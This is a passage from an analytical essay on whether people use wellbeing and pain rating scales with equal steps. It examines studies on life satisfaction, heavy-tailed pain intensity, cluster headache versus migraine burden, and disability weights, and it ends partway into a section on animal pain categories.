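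The sizes of effects were much less stable than their directions. Kaiser and Vendrik calculated how much extra household income an unemployed person would need to be as satisfied as someone who was not unemployed. With equal steps, the figure was about €146,000. It fell to about €93,000 if each step was 1.5 times as large as the one below it, and rose to about €274,000 if each step was smaller than the one below it by the same factor. For disability, the range was €22,000 to €53,000. A government could therefore be confident that unemployment is bad for people but have little idea how much to spend on preventing it.

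### Seventy-three papers rerun

To check these patterns more widely, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, looked for every study of wellbeing published in the top 30 economics journals from January 2010 to May 2025, and managed to reproduce 73 papers. Their database, WellBase, contains 28,522 estimates of how wellbeing varies with things like income, age or a policy reform. About three quarters of the estimates concern life satisfaction.

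To measure how far a scale departs from equal steps, they use an index C, the standard deviation of the step lengths divided by its largest possible value. C ranges from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when a single step contains all the difference. On a scale from 0 to 10 with an average step length of 1, the largest possible standard deviation is 3, so a C of 0.15 means the step lengths have a standard deviation of 0.45. The result in the small example of groups A and B reverses at C ≈ 0.04, so it is very fragile.

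Kaiser and Lepinteur estimated C in four ways, using a sample of 1,268 British adults:

- They told half the participants to treat the steps on a life-satisfaction scale as equal, and compared the two halves' answers. This gave C = 0.105, with slightly wider steps at the bottom.
- They compared people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, as Oswald had done, and found C = 0.111.
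- The same comparison for weight gave C = 0.151.
- They let people who had not received the instruction draw their own scale with sliders. About 42% of them drew equal steps, and the average C was 0.105.

The four methods agreed on how much people bend the scale, but not on where. Kaiser and Lepinteur call scales with C below 0.15 plausible and those above 0.30 unlikely. They then searched for the least distorted scale that would overturn each result. The shares that survive are:

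| Result | Survives any scale with C below 0.15 | Survives any stretching at all |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect, all estimates | 82% | 40% |
| Statistically significant effect stays significant | 92% | 76% |
| Non-significant effect stays non-significant | 70% | 40% |

The first row includes thousands of minor control variables, while the other two cover only the estimates that the papers discuss. Almost none of the discussed effects that were significant at the 5% level changed direction on a plausible scale. About 87% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance on some plausible scale, whereas 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any stretching.

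Bond and Lang were right that most findings can be reversed in principle, but the reversals that matter usually need a scale that people don't seem to use. The problem extends beyond happiness. In the five leading economics journals, stretching the scale could reverse 41% of wellbeing estimates, 56% of those about attitudes to risk and 58% of those about trust.

The relative sizes of effects again depended heavily on the scale. In the nine studies that included both unemployment and household income, the average ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect could range from about 0 to 10 on plausible scales. Part of this range probably comes from studies in which the income effect shrinks almost to zero, which makes the ratio very large. The separately pooled effects imply a narrower range of roughly 1.6 to 4.1, which is still wide enough to change how a budget is allocated.

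Comparisons of suffering usually depend on relative sizes. If the steps on a pain scale are equal, ten hours of pain at 3 is worse than one hour at 9. The least distorted scale that reverses this has a C of about 0.155, which is almost exactly the limit of what Kaiser and Lepinteur call plausible. So if people used pain ratings the way they use life-satisfaction scales, it would be hard to say which pain is worse.

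Comparing medians instead of averages avoids the problem, because stretching a scale doesn't change who is in the middle. But a median doesn't reflect how badly off the people at the bottom are, so it is of little use for weighing severe suffering.

### From feelings to actions

Another way to test a scale is to see whether it predicts what people do. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in 2022 that people's satisfaction with their job, housing or health predicts whether they later "quit", and that the relationship is close to a straight line. Such a regular pattern would be surprising if the numbers were arbitrary.

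As with the patients who marked the line when their pain had halved, a straight-line relationship between ratings and actions doesn't show that the ratings are linear in feeling. Suppose three workers have 1, 4 and 9 units of misery at work and report the square root, so they rate their dissatisfaction 1, 2 and 3. If their chances of leaving also follow the square root, they might be 5%, 10% and 15%. These chances rise in a straight line with the ratings, although misery rises by 3 units from the first worker to the second and by 5 from the second to the third. The straight line shows that ratings and actions curve with misery in the same way, or that neither curves.

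Survey ratings and actions might both compress differences in feeling. People may decide whether to leave a job by consulting the same overall judgment that they report in a survey, and that judgment could compress their feelings before they rate the job or decide whether to leave. The likelihood of acting also has a ceiling, so once someone is certain to leave, making the job ten times worse can't make them any more likely to go.

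### Speakers who want to be understood

Plant's argument that people who want to be understood will use equal steps draws on two ideas. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that conversation is cooperative, so speakers try to say what listeners will interpret correctly. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. When he asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks people would settle on equal steps in a similar way, because they know them from measuring length and weight. He also thinks they would set the ends of the scale at the realistic limits of the feeling, so that a 10 is the most happiness a person could actually have.

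These two conventions conflict if the worst experiences are far more intense than ordinary ones. If 5 is neutral and the worst possible state, at 0, is a hundred times as bad as a bad day, then the bad day would be at 4.95 on a scale with equal steps, and anyone who had to give a whole number would call it a 5. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng raised a similar worry and proposed a scale stretched at both ends. Plant's objection that a stranger could not guess the curve counts against any particular proposal, but it doesn't explain how people could fit both a bad day and torture on a useful scale with equal steps. They may leave torture out when they choose the endpoints.

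Plant also points to evidence that happiness ratings fluctuate by about the same amount from week to week whether people are happy or unhappy. On a logarithmic scale, he argues, the ratings of very happy people should hardly move, because each point would cover so much happiness. This assumes that real mood swings are the same size at every level of happiness. If they grow in proportion to happiness, ratings on a logarithmic scale would also fluctuate by about the same amount at every level.

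The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that compares ways of improving wellbeing, asked 128 people in Britain more directly in a pilot survey that Plant and Kaiser both worked on. Shown several ways of using a life-satisfaction scale, 56% said they used equal steps. That supports Plant's claim that equal steps are the most popular choice, but a convention that 44% of people don't follow is weak. In the 2025 study, which had more flexible sliders, the share was only 42%. The others bent the scale in different directions. About 11% chose the preset curve with wider steps at the bottom and 9% chose the one with wider steps at the top, which would partly cancel out in an average.

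People agreed even less about the endpoints. For the top of the scale, 34% thought of the most satisfied any human could be, while 42% thought of the most satisfied they personally could become. Only 70% used the same kind of limit at both ends.

Pilot participants also said what 0, 5 and 10 would mean on scales for height and income. Their average answers for height were 138, 169 and 197 cm, which are almost evenly spaced. For income they were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half. A few very large answers raised the top average, but the contrast makes sense because incomes vary far more than heights. If suffering is distributed more like income than like height, people may stretch their scales to fit the extremes, and the tests on height would not reveal it.

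Picking a straight line from a set of pictures is also easy, and people may never have thought about their steps before someone asked. Fabian and colleagues had about 100 British residents think aloud in interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. Participants rarely described their use of the scale as linear. Many never used the top of it, and older people were more likely to rate how their life had gone than how it was going. People may use roughly equal steps without mentioning them, and the interview paper is a first draft, so this weakens Plant's case less than it seems to. But it suggests that many of the 56% were choosing a description that looked sensible rather than reporting a rule they had followed.

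The interviews also suggested that major shocks change what the points on the scale mean to people. This could explain why people with spinal cord injuries eventually report life satisfaction close to their earlier levels, even though depression and suicide remain more common among them, but they may instead have adapted. Plant thinks people rarely change their scales this much. He cites a study by Kaiser in which only about 6,000 of 75,000 people gave inconsistent accounts of whether their life had improved over the past year. Even if all of them had changed their scales, no standard finding would have reversed. However, the people whose scales change most may be those who have had the worst experiences, and they are a small part of any general survey.

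### Too few people near zero

General surveys contain very little information about the bottom of the scale. In the ten-point American survey that Kaiser and Vendrik used, 0.5% of people chose the lowest answer and 1.4% chose one of the lowest two. In a sample of 1,268 people with the same spread of answers, about 6 would choose the lowest answer and about 17 would choose one of the lowest two. The lowest steps were also the most irregular in Studer's Dutch data, because so few people chose them.

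This limits what the index C can show about extreme suffering. If one step on a scale from 0 to 10 covered a hundred times as much as each of the others, C would be about 0.91, three times the level that Kaiser and Lepinteur call unlikely. Their four tests seem to rule out such an uneven scale, but two concern height and weight, and the other two rely on people who were mostly fairly satisfied with their lives.

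Life satisfaction is also a judgment about a whole life, not a measure of hedonic intensity. Someone who has an hour of agony every month might still rate their life at 7, and they are unlikely to answer a survey during that hour. The evidence for nearly equal steps in everyday life satisfaction is therefore compatible with a sharp bend in how people rate extreme experiences, such as the one some have proposed above 8 out of 10.

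## The survey behind heavy-tailed intensity

The idea of a sharp bend above 8 comes from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). They argue that the most intense pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and that people can reach these extremes often enough for policymakers to care. The rival view, which they call constrained valence, is that the range is at most tenfold, or that anything beyond that is too rare to matter.

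Despite its name, the heavy-tailed intensity hypothesis is mainly a claim about the range of intensity. Gómez-Emilsson (2019) had gone further in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, written for the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness. He concluded that a small percentage of experiences contains the bulk of all suffering. A wide range of intensity isn't enough to show that. Someone who has an hour of mild discomfort every day for 60 years has about 22,000 hours of it. If they also have one hour of agony in their life, and agony is a hundred times as intense, that hour makes up less than half a percent of their total suffering. The total across all people also depends on how many have far more than one such hour, and the survey behind the hypothesis didn't measure hours.

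### Ninety-seven people and their worst experiences

In 2019, Gómez-Emilsson paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, $1.75 each to describe their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences. He received 110 responses and kept 97 after discarding 13 that seemed to come from bots. Respondents rated their experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, then typed how many times worse their worst pain was than their second worst, and did the same for pleasure.

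The median answer was 2 for both. After removing ambiguous answers, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy had 77 left for pain, and the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 5. They also excluded five people who said their worst pain was at least a hundred times as bad as their second worst.

They get from a ratio of 2 to a range of 100 by imagining the step repeated. If each step down from the worst pain halves the intensity, six steps cover a 64-fold range and seven cover 128-fold. They say about six would be enough, and find it hard to believe that so few steps separate the worst experiences from the mildest.

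But the answers don't show that the lower steps are as large as the top one. Suppose someone's pains have true intensities of 10, 5, 4.5, 4 and so on down to 1. The worst is twice as intense as the second worst, but only ten times as intense as the mildest.

Even when the tail is heavy, the ratios between successive experiences shrink further down a person's ranking. If intensity follows a power law in which the chance of an experience exceeding intensity x falls as 1/x, the median ratio between a person's worst and second-worst experiences is exactly 2, as in the survey. The median ratio is √2 ≈ 1.41 between the second and third, and about 1.26 between the third and fourth. Covering a hundredfold range takes about 56 steps on average. Most adults have had more than 56 pains, so the range could still be that wide, but this assumes a power law.

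The respondents also compared their second-worst pain with their third-worst, which would have shown directly whether the steps shrink. But Gómez-Emilsson left the word "better" in the question where he meant "worse", so he had to ignore the answers.

### Twice as bad in what sense

The most common entries on the list of worst pains were the death of a father (19 mentions), childbirth (16) and the death of a grandmother (13). Car accidents, kidney stones and migraines followed, with 9 each. Gómez-Emilsson admits that the questions didn't specify physical or psychological pain, or the worst minute of someone's life or the worst month. A person who says that losing a parent was five times worse than breaking an arm may be thinking of how long the grief lasted or what the loss meant to them, rather than the hedonic intensity of the grief.

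People may also exaggerate or use numbers loosely. When asked "how many times worse", they will probably give a whole number, and 2 is the smallest one that expresses any difference. Someone whose worst pain was slightly worse than their second worst might well type 2 rather than 1.2.

Many respondents struggled with the numbers. For pain, three people answered zero and three gave a figure between zero and one. Eight said "one times" although their slider scores differed, and another twelve rated their second-worst pain above their worst. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy could use the pain answers of 65 of the 97 respondents in every analysis.

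The survey's wording may have caused some of the confusion. The 2019 essay quotes the pleasure question as asking how many times better the second-best experience was than the best, which is backwards. If respondents saw that version, 0.5 was a sensible answer, and seven people gave a figure between zero and one.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that exaggeration and poor numeracy could distort the results, and suggest a larger survey should include questions that test for both. They also point out a bias in the other direction. Respondents gave their slider scores first, so some may have calculated the ratio from those scores instead of consulting their memory. Someone who had entered 10 and 8 might have typed 1.25 to be consistent.

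The paper describes the respondents as highly educated because the survey required a "master's qualification". According to the 2019 essay, this was Mechanical Turk's "Masters" badge, which workers earn for a good record of completed tasks. Only 90 of the 110 places required it.

### Running out of scale

Few respondents can have worked out the ratio that way. Of the 65 people who gave consistent answers about pain, 86% described a larger ratio than their own scores implied, and 65% described one at least 1.5 times as large. The median scores were 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, a ratio of 1.2.

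The result seems to conflict with the experiments in which people's ratio judgments matched their marks on a line. Participants in those experiments judged pain they were feeling or had felt moments earlier, while survey respondents compared memories, sometimes decades old, of very different kinds of pain. The survey's slider also had verbal labels, which the lines lacked. A 3 was pain that "can be ignored", and an 8 was pain so intense that it was hard to think of anything else. A respondent whose worst pain was twice as bad as the next would have had to put the second at 5 or below to get the ratio right. But if the second pain had also made it hard to think of anything else, it matched the label for 8.

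Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the scale has a kink. People use roughly equal steps up to about 8 or 9, as Plant's argument about communication predicts, and then squeeze a much wider range of intensity into the rest of the scale. Someone who has used most of the scale to separate mild from moderate pain has little room left for extreme pain. Surveys of everyday life would rarely detect the kink because so few people are at the extremes when they answer.

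This could reconcile the two bodies of evidence, but it undermines the argument from repeated halving. If the scale has equal steps and a true zero up to 8, going from 8 down to 1 takes only three halvings. The survey's median step at the top adds a fourth, for a 16-fold range. If 8 stands for 8 units and a pain at 9.6 is twice as intense, then above the kink at 8 the scale rises to 16 units at 9.6 and, at the same rate, 18 at 10. To get a hundredfold range from these figures, the mildest pain would have to sit below 0.2 on the scale, or the worst possible pain would have to be far beyond anything the typical respondent had felt. The second option is plausible, since most people have never been tortured, but then the hundredfold figure is a guess about experiences that the survey didn't cover.

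A steeper kink at 8 also conflicts with the ratings of the hospital patients, whose average mark fell from 84 mm to 42 mm when they felt their pain had halved. Suppose 8 stands for 8 units and 10 for 100, with a straight line between them. A mark of 8.4 then stands for about 26 units, and half of that is at about 8.1, but the patients' average fell to 4.2. They may have used the word "half" loosely, but this kink would require them to use it for a fall of about 84%. The comparison doesn't test a kink that begins at 9, because the average patient started below it.

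The position of the kink, where the scale becomes steeper, can decide which of two experiences counts as worse. Ten hours at 3 count as 30 units. If the scale steepens only above 9, an hour at 9 counts as 9 units, so the ten hours at 3 are worse. If it steepens from 8 and 10 stands for 100, the hour at 9 counts as 54 units and is worse. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy advise analysts to check whether their conclusions hold if the stretch from 8 to 10 covers as much as the stretch from 0 to 8. The hour at 9 would then count as only 12 units, so this check wouldn't reveal the reversal.

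### Simulated lives

The evidence about the tail comes from a simulation. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy simulated people who each had 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences, and drew the intensities from either a normal distribution (a bell curve) or a lognormal one. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of intensity follows a bell curve, which gives the intensities a long upper tail. They calculated the ratio between each person's two most intense experiences and compared the results with the survey's answers about pleasure. The lognormal distribution fitted better in all three cases, and especially closely with 1,000 experiences.

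Before comparing the curves, however, they rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the test compared the curves' shapes and ignored how large the ratios were. The only lognormal they plotted had a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale. With 1,000 experiences, it produces a median ratio of about 1.2, well below the 2 that respondents reported. The rescaling also gives one respondent a great deal of influence. The largest answer about pleasure was 99, so the median answer of 2 became about 0.01. Almost any very skewed distribution would seem to fit that curve better than a bell curve would.

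A lognormal distribution can match the median of 2, but the range it implies depends on how many experiences people were choosing from, which they were not asked. With ten experiences, the standard deviation of log intensity must be about 1.7, and the worst experience is typically about 180 times as intense as the mildest. With 1,000 experiences, it must be about 3.3, and the ratio of worst to mildest typically exceeds a billion. The 2019 essay used a standard deviation of 5 and one experience for each day of a 45-year-old's life. In that simulation, a person's worst day is usually hundreds of millions of times as bad as a typical one.

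If we take the answers at face value, a bell curve fits them badly. In the 2019 simulation it never produced a ratio much above 1.3, though Gómez-Emilsson concedes that other settings might produce higher ones. So the survey gives some reason to think that remembered extremes stand out more than a bell curve would predict, but it isn't enough to distinguish a 20-fold range from a 200-fold one.

### Scales that are logarithmic by decree

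Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also cite people who have spent years rating severe pain. The entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insect sting him, rated their stings from 1 to 4. In an interview, he said that one sting at each level is like ten at the level below, so ten honey bee stings (rated 2) equal one harvester ant sting (rated 3). A 4 would then be a thousand times as painful as a 1. In *Pain and Lethality Induced by Insect Stings* (2019), Schmidt more cautiously calls the scale "semi-quantitative".

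The other example is the Kip scale for cluster headaches, which are among the most painful conditions known. OUCH(UK)'s *The Kip Scale* credits it to Bob Kipple, who defined each level in words. At level 5 the patient is "still not a 'pacer'", and at 7 sleep is "not an option". The rule that a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5 comes from a pain tracker based on Kipple's scale, built by Bob Wold of the patient organisation Clusterbusters. The tracker multiplies points for the length of an attack by points for its intensity. Levels 1, 2 and 3 earn one, two and three intensity points, so the bottom of the scale isn't logarithmic.

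Both men know more about severe pain than most researchers, and their impressions deserve some weight. But they chose the spacing of their scales themselves, and that doesn't show that hospital patients space an ordinary 0–10 scale the same way. Showing that a harvester ant sting hurts ten times as much as a bee sting would require a separate measurement.

### What a nervous system could support

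Neurons need time to recover between firings, which limits how much activity a brain can produce. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy argue that this limit could be far above everyday experience, so it doesn't rule out large differences in how intense feelings are. That seems right, and intensity might depend on how many neurons fire as well as how fast each one does.

Their own neurological argument has a similar gap. Neuronal avalanches are bursts of activity in which neurons set off other neurons, and researchers who recorded them in macaques found that their sizes follow a power law. The intensity of a feeling would also have a heavy tail if it were proportional to the size of an avalanche, but not if it were proportional to the logarithm of the size. We can't determine which is true from recordings of avalanches alone, and scientists dispute some of the power laws.

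Plant objects that intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection should make them only as strong as they need to be to change behaviour. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy answer that the brain has to combine many separate reasons for feeling good or bad. These rarely all occur together, but the capacity for feeling must be large enough for when they do. This explains how the extremes could go well beyond the normal range, but not why feelings wouldn't stop intensifying once they were strong enough to force action. The reasons would also have to multiply one another to produce a lognormal distribution. If they add up instead, the result tends towards a bell curve, as Gómez-Emilsson and Percy note elsewhere in the paper.

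### Counting the smallest noticeable steps

Critics could also say that "a hundredfold" reflects only the scale used to measure pain. Measuring the same objects to the nearest millimetre instead of the nearest metre will record a wider range of lengths. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy respond with a thought experiment, the "integer experience test". An experimenter increases a person's pain from zero by tiny amounts, counting one step each time the person notices a difference, until the person passes out or stops noticing any increase. If we could switch the same person between a heavy-tailed mind and a constrained one, they would report more steps with the heavy-tailed mind, and they would feel the extra steps.

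The thought experiment shows that the dispute could be about more than labels. But the number of steps may not measure the range of suffering, because the steps may not be equally bad. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the original stimulus. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. The 2019 essay offers two explanations. The senses may compress the signal before we feel it, so that each noticeable step adds the same amount of feeling. Or the feeling may grow in proportion to the stimulus, and we notice a change only when it is a large enough fraction of the feeling.

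Gómez-Emilsson prefers the second explanation for pleasure and pain. Gómez-Emilsson (2022), in *Review of Log Scales*, says that a "Just-Noticeable Pinprick" makes no sense as a unit for measuring the worst pains, and proposes that each noticeable step multiplies the feeling by a constant. Suppose the constant is 1.1. A tenfold range then takes

log 10 / log 1.1 ≈ 24 steps,

and a hundredfold range takes 48. The heavy-tailed mind has ten times the range of the constrained one but reports only twice as many steps. If each step added the same amount instead, it would report ten times as many. A larger count might also mean only that the person can detect finer differences, as Knutsson objects to Edgeworth's version of this unit. To turn a count of steps into an amount of suffering, we would first need to know how much worse each step feels than the one before.

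## Cluster headache against migraine

Which of two diseases causes more suffering can depend on how steeply the pain scale rises, meaning how much worse each step is than the one below it. Cluster headache causes attacks of extreme pain behind one eye, usually lasting 15 minutes to three hours. Patients have three or four attacks a day during bouts lasting weeks. Migraine is usually less painful, but its attacks last longer and it affects hundreds of times as many people. In 2024 Alfredo Parra, who took up the subject at Gómez-Emilsson's suggestion, built a computer model of the pain that cluster headache causes worldwide. He used it to calculate how steeply the scale would have to rise for cluster headache to cause more suffering than migraine.

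### Thirteen hundred hours to one

Parra started from a pooled estimate that 53 adults in 100,000 have cluster headache in a given year. He simulated about 3,000 patients, drawing the number, length and intensity of their attacks from medical studies, and scaled the results up to the world's adult population. The totals are in person-years, where one person-year could be one person in pain all year or twelve people in pain for a month each.

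| | Cluster headache | Migraine |
|---|---|---|
| People affected in a year | 3 million | 1.16 billion |
| Share of the year spent in attacks | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Person-years in pain | 74,200 | about 98 million |

In total, people spend about 1,300 times as long in migraine as in cluster headache. Parra estimated that 46,200 of the 74,200 person-years in cluster headache are spent at a pain level of 7 out of 10 or above, including 13,600 at 9 or above.

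He later lowered the last figure to 8,569 in a research paper, *The Heavy Tail of Extreme Pain Exacerbates Health Inequality*. An academic journal has accepted the paper, according to the campaign page *The most painful condition known to medicine demands urgent action*. Parra attributes the change mainly to a new estimate of how many attacks are severe. The new figure equals about 3.1 million days a year. The paper's tests of its assumptions give a range of 700,000 to 11 million days.

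Other inputs are also uncertain. The 2024 model uses a figure of 20% for the share of patients with the chronic form, in which the breaks between bouts are short or absent, while *Chronic Cluster Headache Is a Rare Disease* gives a share of 3.5% to 13.7%. Chronic patients without treatment spend the most time in pain (596 hours a year), so a smaller share would lower the total. The number of patients could be from 1.5 to 5.4 million. But errors of this size are small compared with a ratio of 1,300, and the comparison depends almost entirely on intensity.

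### Ratings that pile up at 10

The best evidence on intensity comes from Mark Burish and colleagues (2021), who asked 1,604 people with cluster headache to rate its pain and that of any other painful conditions they had experienced. The average ratings were 9.7 for cluster headache, 7.2 for labour, 6.9 for kidney stones, 6.0 for gunshot wounds and 5.4 for migraine. The 663 people who had also had migraine each rated both conditions, so any differences in how people use the scale matter less for that comparison.

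But these were overall judgments from memory, and a typical attack may be milder. In *Cluster Headache Impact Questionnaire (CHIQ)*, 196 patients who were having attacks at the time gave an average intensity of 7.7. Diary results vary. In one study, 57 patients recorded 500 attacks with a median intensity of about 7, but they had treated most of them. In another, 42 patients each recorded one "typical" untreated attack, and the average was 9.2.

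The survey may also understate the pain because of a ceiling effect, since the 72% of respondents who chose 10 could go no higher. Parra suggests estimating the pain above 10 by assuming that the true values follow a bell curve that continues past 10. A curve with an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 1.7 fits well. If everyone above 10 on it answers 10, then 72% of the answers are 10s and the average is 9.7, as in the survey.

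If the bell curve assumption is right, the ceiling hides a little over one point. But the answers don't show that it is right, and some patients may not have felt limited by the scale. If 10 means the worst pain imaginable, a patient who can imagine nothing worse than cluster headache will rate it 10 however intense it is.

### The factor that reverses the ranking

Parra gave pain at 10 a weight of 1 and reduced the weight by a constant factor for each point below that. With all pain counted, cluster headache overtakes migraine only when each additional point of pain multiplies the weight by nearly six, which gives weights of about 0.18 at 9, 0.03 at 8 and 0.005 at 7.

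The averages from Burish's survey give a similar answer. Suppose every hour of cluster headache is at 9.7 and every hour of migraine at 5.4. The gap of 4.3 points then has to make up for about 1,327 times as many hours of migraine, so the factor b must satisfy

b^4.3 > 1,327, so b > 1,327^(1/4.3) ≈ 5.3.

If we correct for the ceiling and use 11 instead of 9.7, a factor of 3.6 is enough. If we use the questionnaire's 7.7, the factor has to be about 23.

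A factor of six per point is extreme, since it makes pain at 10 about ten million times as bad as pain at 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have published a claim that the range is at least a hundredfold, but they told Parra privately that their central estimate was closer to ten-thousandfold. That is a factor of about 2.8 per point, which leaves migraine well ahead. Parra writes in his summary that a ten-thousandfold difference between the mildest and the worst pain is enough for cluster headache to lead, but this is inconsistent with his thresholds.

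Even a factor of two, if it is meant to describe how pain feels, is hard to reconcile with the hospital patients' marks, which fell by half when the patients said their pain had halved. Someone could defend a factor of six as a moral weighting, but would need a separate argument.

If pain below 7 counts for nothing, a factor of about 1.8 is enough (weights of 0.58 at 9, 0.32 at 8 and 0.17 at 7). This assumption is less modest than the low factor suggests, because the result depends mostly on the cut-off, which excludes almost all migraine hours. Judging from the thresholds, Parra's model puts only about one migraine hour in a thousand at 7 or above.

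That proportion is a guess, because Parra had no data on how migraine pain is distributed on the 0 to 10 scale. He drew a curve for illustration and let users of the model change it. He gives the curve a median of 4.2, a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2. These can't all be right, because the mean and median of a smooth curve always differ by less than one standard deviation. Large population surveys don't provide this data either. *The burden of headache disorders among adults in Peru* recorded pain only as mild, moderate or severe, and *The burden of headache disorders in the adult population of Morocco* used "not bad", "quite bad" and "very bad".

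The result is very sensitive to this guess. If one migraine hour in a hundred reached 7, migraine would account for about 984,000 person-years of severe pain, against 46,200 for cluster headache. Migraine would then outweigh cluster headache even with the milder hours left out. At the lowest weight, 0.17, its severe hours would still total about 167,000 weighted person-years, while cluster headache could not exceed 46,200 even at full weight.

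### Why a disability weight stops at 1

Governments and funders mostly rank diseases using the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that measures lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. As Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study*, the GBD attributes no deaths to headache, so the burden is simply

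people affected × share of time in attacks × disability weight.

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Migraine has a weight of 0.441, and multiplying that by 98 million person-years gives the 43 million DALYs that the GBD reported for 2021.

The weights come from large surveys of the public. Respondents read short descriptions of two people and said which one was healthier. Other questions compared programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent illness, and the answers were used to set the weights relative to death. The description of migraine mentions "severe, throbbing head pain" and nausea that sometimes keep a person in bed. Tension-type headache, described as moderate, got a weight of 0.037, about a twelfth of migraine's. That gap depends heavily on the wording, and Husøy and colleagues doubt that the descriptions capture the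 conditions well. The survey designers kept the descriptions short and avoided subjective terms, which would make it hard to describe agony.

Cluster headache has no disability weight in the GBD, which among headache disorders covers only migraine, tension-type headache and headaches caused by overusing medication. *Global, regional, and national burden of headache disorders, 1990–2023* (Husøy, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 2.9 billion people had a headache disorder in 2023, and it improved the figures for time spent in attacks with data on 41,653 people from 18 countries. Measuring the prevalence of cluster headache as reliably would probably take surveys of more than 100,000 people in several parts of the world. The GBD also leaves out the time between attacks, when many patients are afraid of the next one.

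At a 2025 symposium in Stockholm, Mario Peres, president-elect of the International Headache Society, proposed adding cluster headache with a weight of 0.70. Parra, who was there, reports in *Most painful condition known to mankind* that the highest existing weight is 0.79, for a combination of severe stroke, heart failure and dementia. But a weight of 0.70 would give cluster headache only about 52,000 DALYs, less than 1/800 of migraine's total, and even the maximum weight of 1 would give it only 74,200.

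A weight of 1 counts an hour in an attack as no worse than an hour lost to death, and some patients would disagree. Caroline Ran, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute, told the symposium that nearly half of a group of Swedish patients had reported suicidal thoughts, compared with about 9% of the general population. That is a reason to want a scale that includes states worse than death, although it doesn't measure how bad an attack is.

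Health economists have one. They often measure health in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in full health is worth 1, death is worth 0, and states worse than death have negative values. To find the value u of a condition, they use time trade-offs. Someone who thinks ten years in the condition is as good as six years in full health gives it a value of 0.6. For a state worse than death, the interviewer offers ten healthy years followed by ten years in the condition, and asks how many healthy years alone would be just as good. If the answer is 4, then

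10 + 10u = 4, so u = −0.6.

The answer can't be less than zero years, so u can't fall below −1. An older method compares immediate death with y years in the condition followed by 10 − y healthy years. If the two seem equally good, u = −(10 − y)/y. The shortest period offered is three months, so the lowest possible value is −39. Researchers often rescaled the negative values so that none fell below −1, to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the average. In both methods, the design of the question limits how low a state can score.

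Those limits are far too narrow for this comparison. Dividing migraine's 43 million DALYs by 74,200 person-years gives about 585. The two diseases therefore tie if an average hour of cluster headache is as bad as losing 585 hours of healthy life, or about 24 days, which corresponds to a value of −584. The figure is still useful because it restates the threshold without the 0–10 scale. Researchers could ask patients how much healthy life they would give up to avoid an attack, although the answers would reflect what patients choose as well as what they feel.

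### Counting the worst days separately

Jonathan Leighton, who founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), has proposed measures that don't need a weight for every level of pain. Years Lived with Severe Suffering counts time at pain level 7 or above, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering counts time at 9 or above. Parra's 2024 model gives 46,200 years and about 5 million days for cluster headache. Because both measures leave out mild pain, a large amount of it can't hide a small amount of agony. They suit people who think the worst suffering should come first however much milder suffering there is.

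Parra concludes that anyone with this priority should clearly put cluster headache before migraine. That seems right for individual patients, since his figures imply that the average person with cluster headache spends about 39 hours a year at 9 or above. But migraine could easily cause more extreme pain worldwide. The totals would be equal if one in every 7,200 hours of migraine reached 9. Burish's survey included 506 people who rated cluster headache at 10 and had also had migraine, and eight of them (1.6%) rated migraine at 9 or above. If the same share of all migraine patients spent 1% of their attack time at that level, migraine would cause slightly more extreme pain than cluster headache.

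The counts also depend on everyone meaning the same thing by a 9. In a pilot survey by OPIS, 45 people with cluster headache estimated an average of 112 days a year at 9 or 10, and 22 people with migraine estimated 35. Thirteen people with tinnitus, a constant ringing in the ears, estimated more than either group, at 119 days. The cluster headache figure is nearly 70 times what Parra's model implies. OPIS recruited partly through patient groups, which attract people with severe cases, and it acknowledges that respondents almost certainly overestimated many durations.

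A sharp cut-off also gives odd results for treatment. Under a count of extreme days, a drug that reduces an attack from 10 to 9 gets no credit, while one that reduces it from 9 to 8.9 gets as much credit as if it had prevented the whole attack.

### Where the next dollar goes

Research funders follow burden rankings, which disadvantage cluster headache. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) estimates that funding for the condition in rich countries is at least $2.7 million, which it describes as very small.

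But for a donor with a fixed sum to spend, what matters is how much suffering the money would prevent, not which disease causes more in total. The number of people with migraine matters little if the money can help only a small fraction of them. High-flow oxygen can stop a cluster headache within minutes, but many patients can't get it because of prescription rules, insurance gaps or doctors who don't know about it. If preventing an hour of cluster headache cost the same as preventing an hour of migraine, cluster headache would come first on any scale that rates it as more painful. If it cost ten times as much, the 4.3-point gap in Burish's ratings would have to offset a factor of 10 instead of 1,327, so each point would need to multiply the weight by only 10^(1/4.3) ≈ 1.7.

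## Four grades of animal pain and the weights put on them

Farmed animals can't rate their pain from 0 to 10, so anyone comparing its causes has to infer intensity from how the animals behave. Two organisations that help donors choose animal charities rely on a method for this from the institute where Schuck-Paim and colleagues work. In the Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories*, "pain" covers any unpleasant feeling, including hunger and fear, and falls into four classes:

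| Class | Everyday activity | Can the animal ignore it? | What relieves it |
|---|---|---|---|
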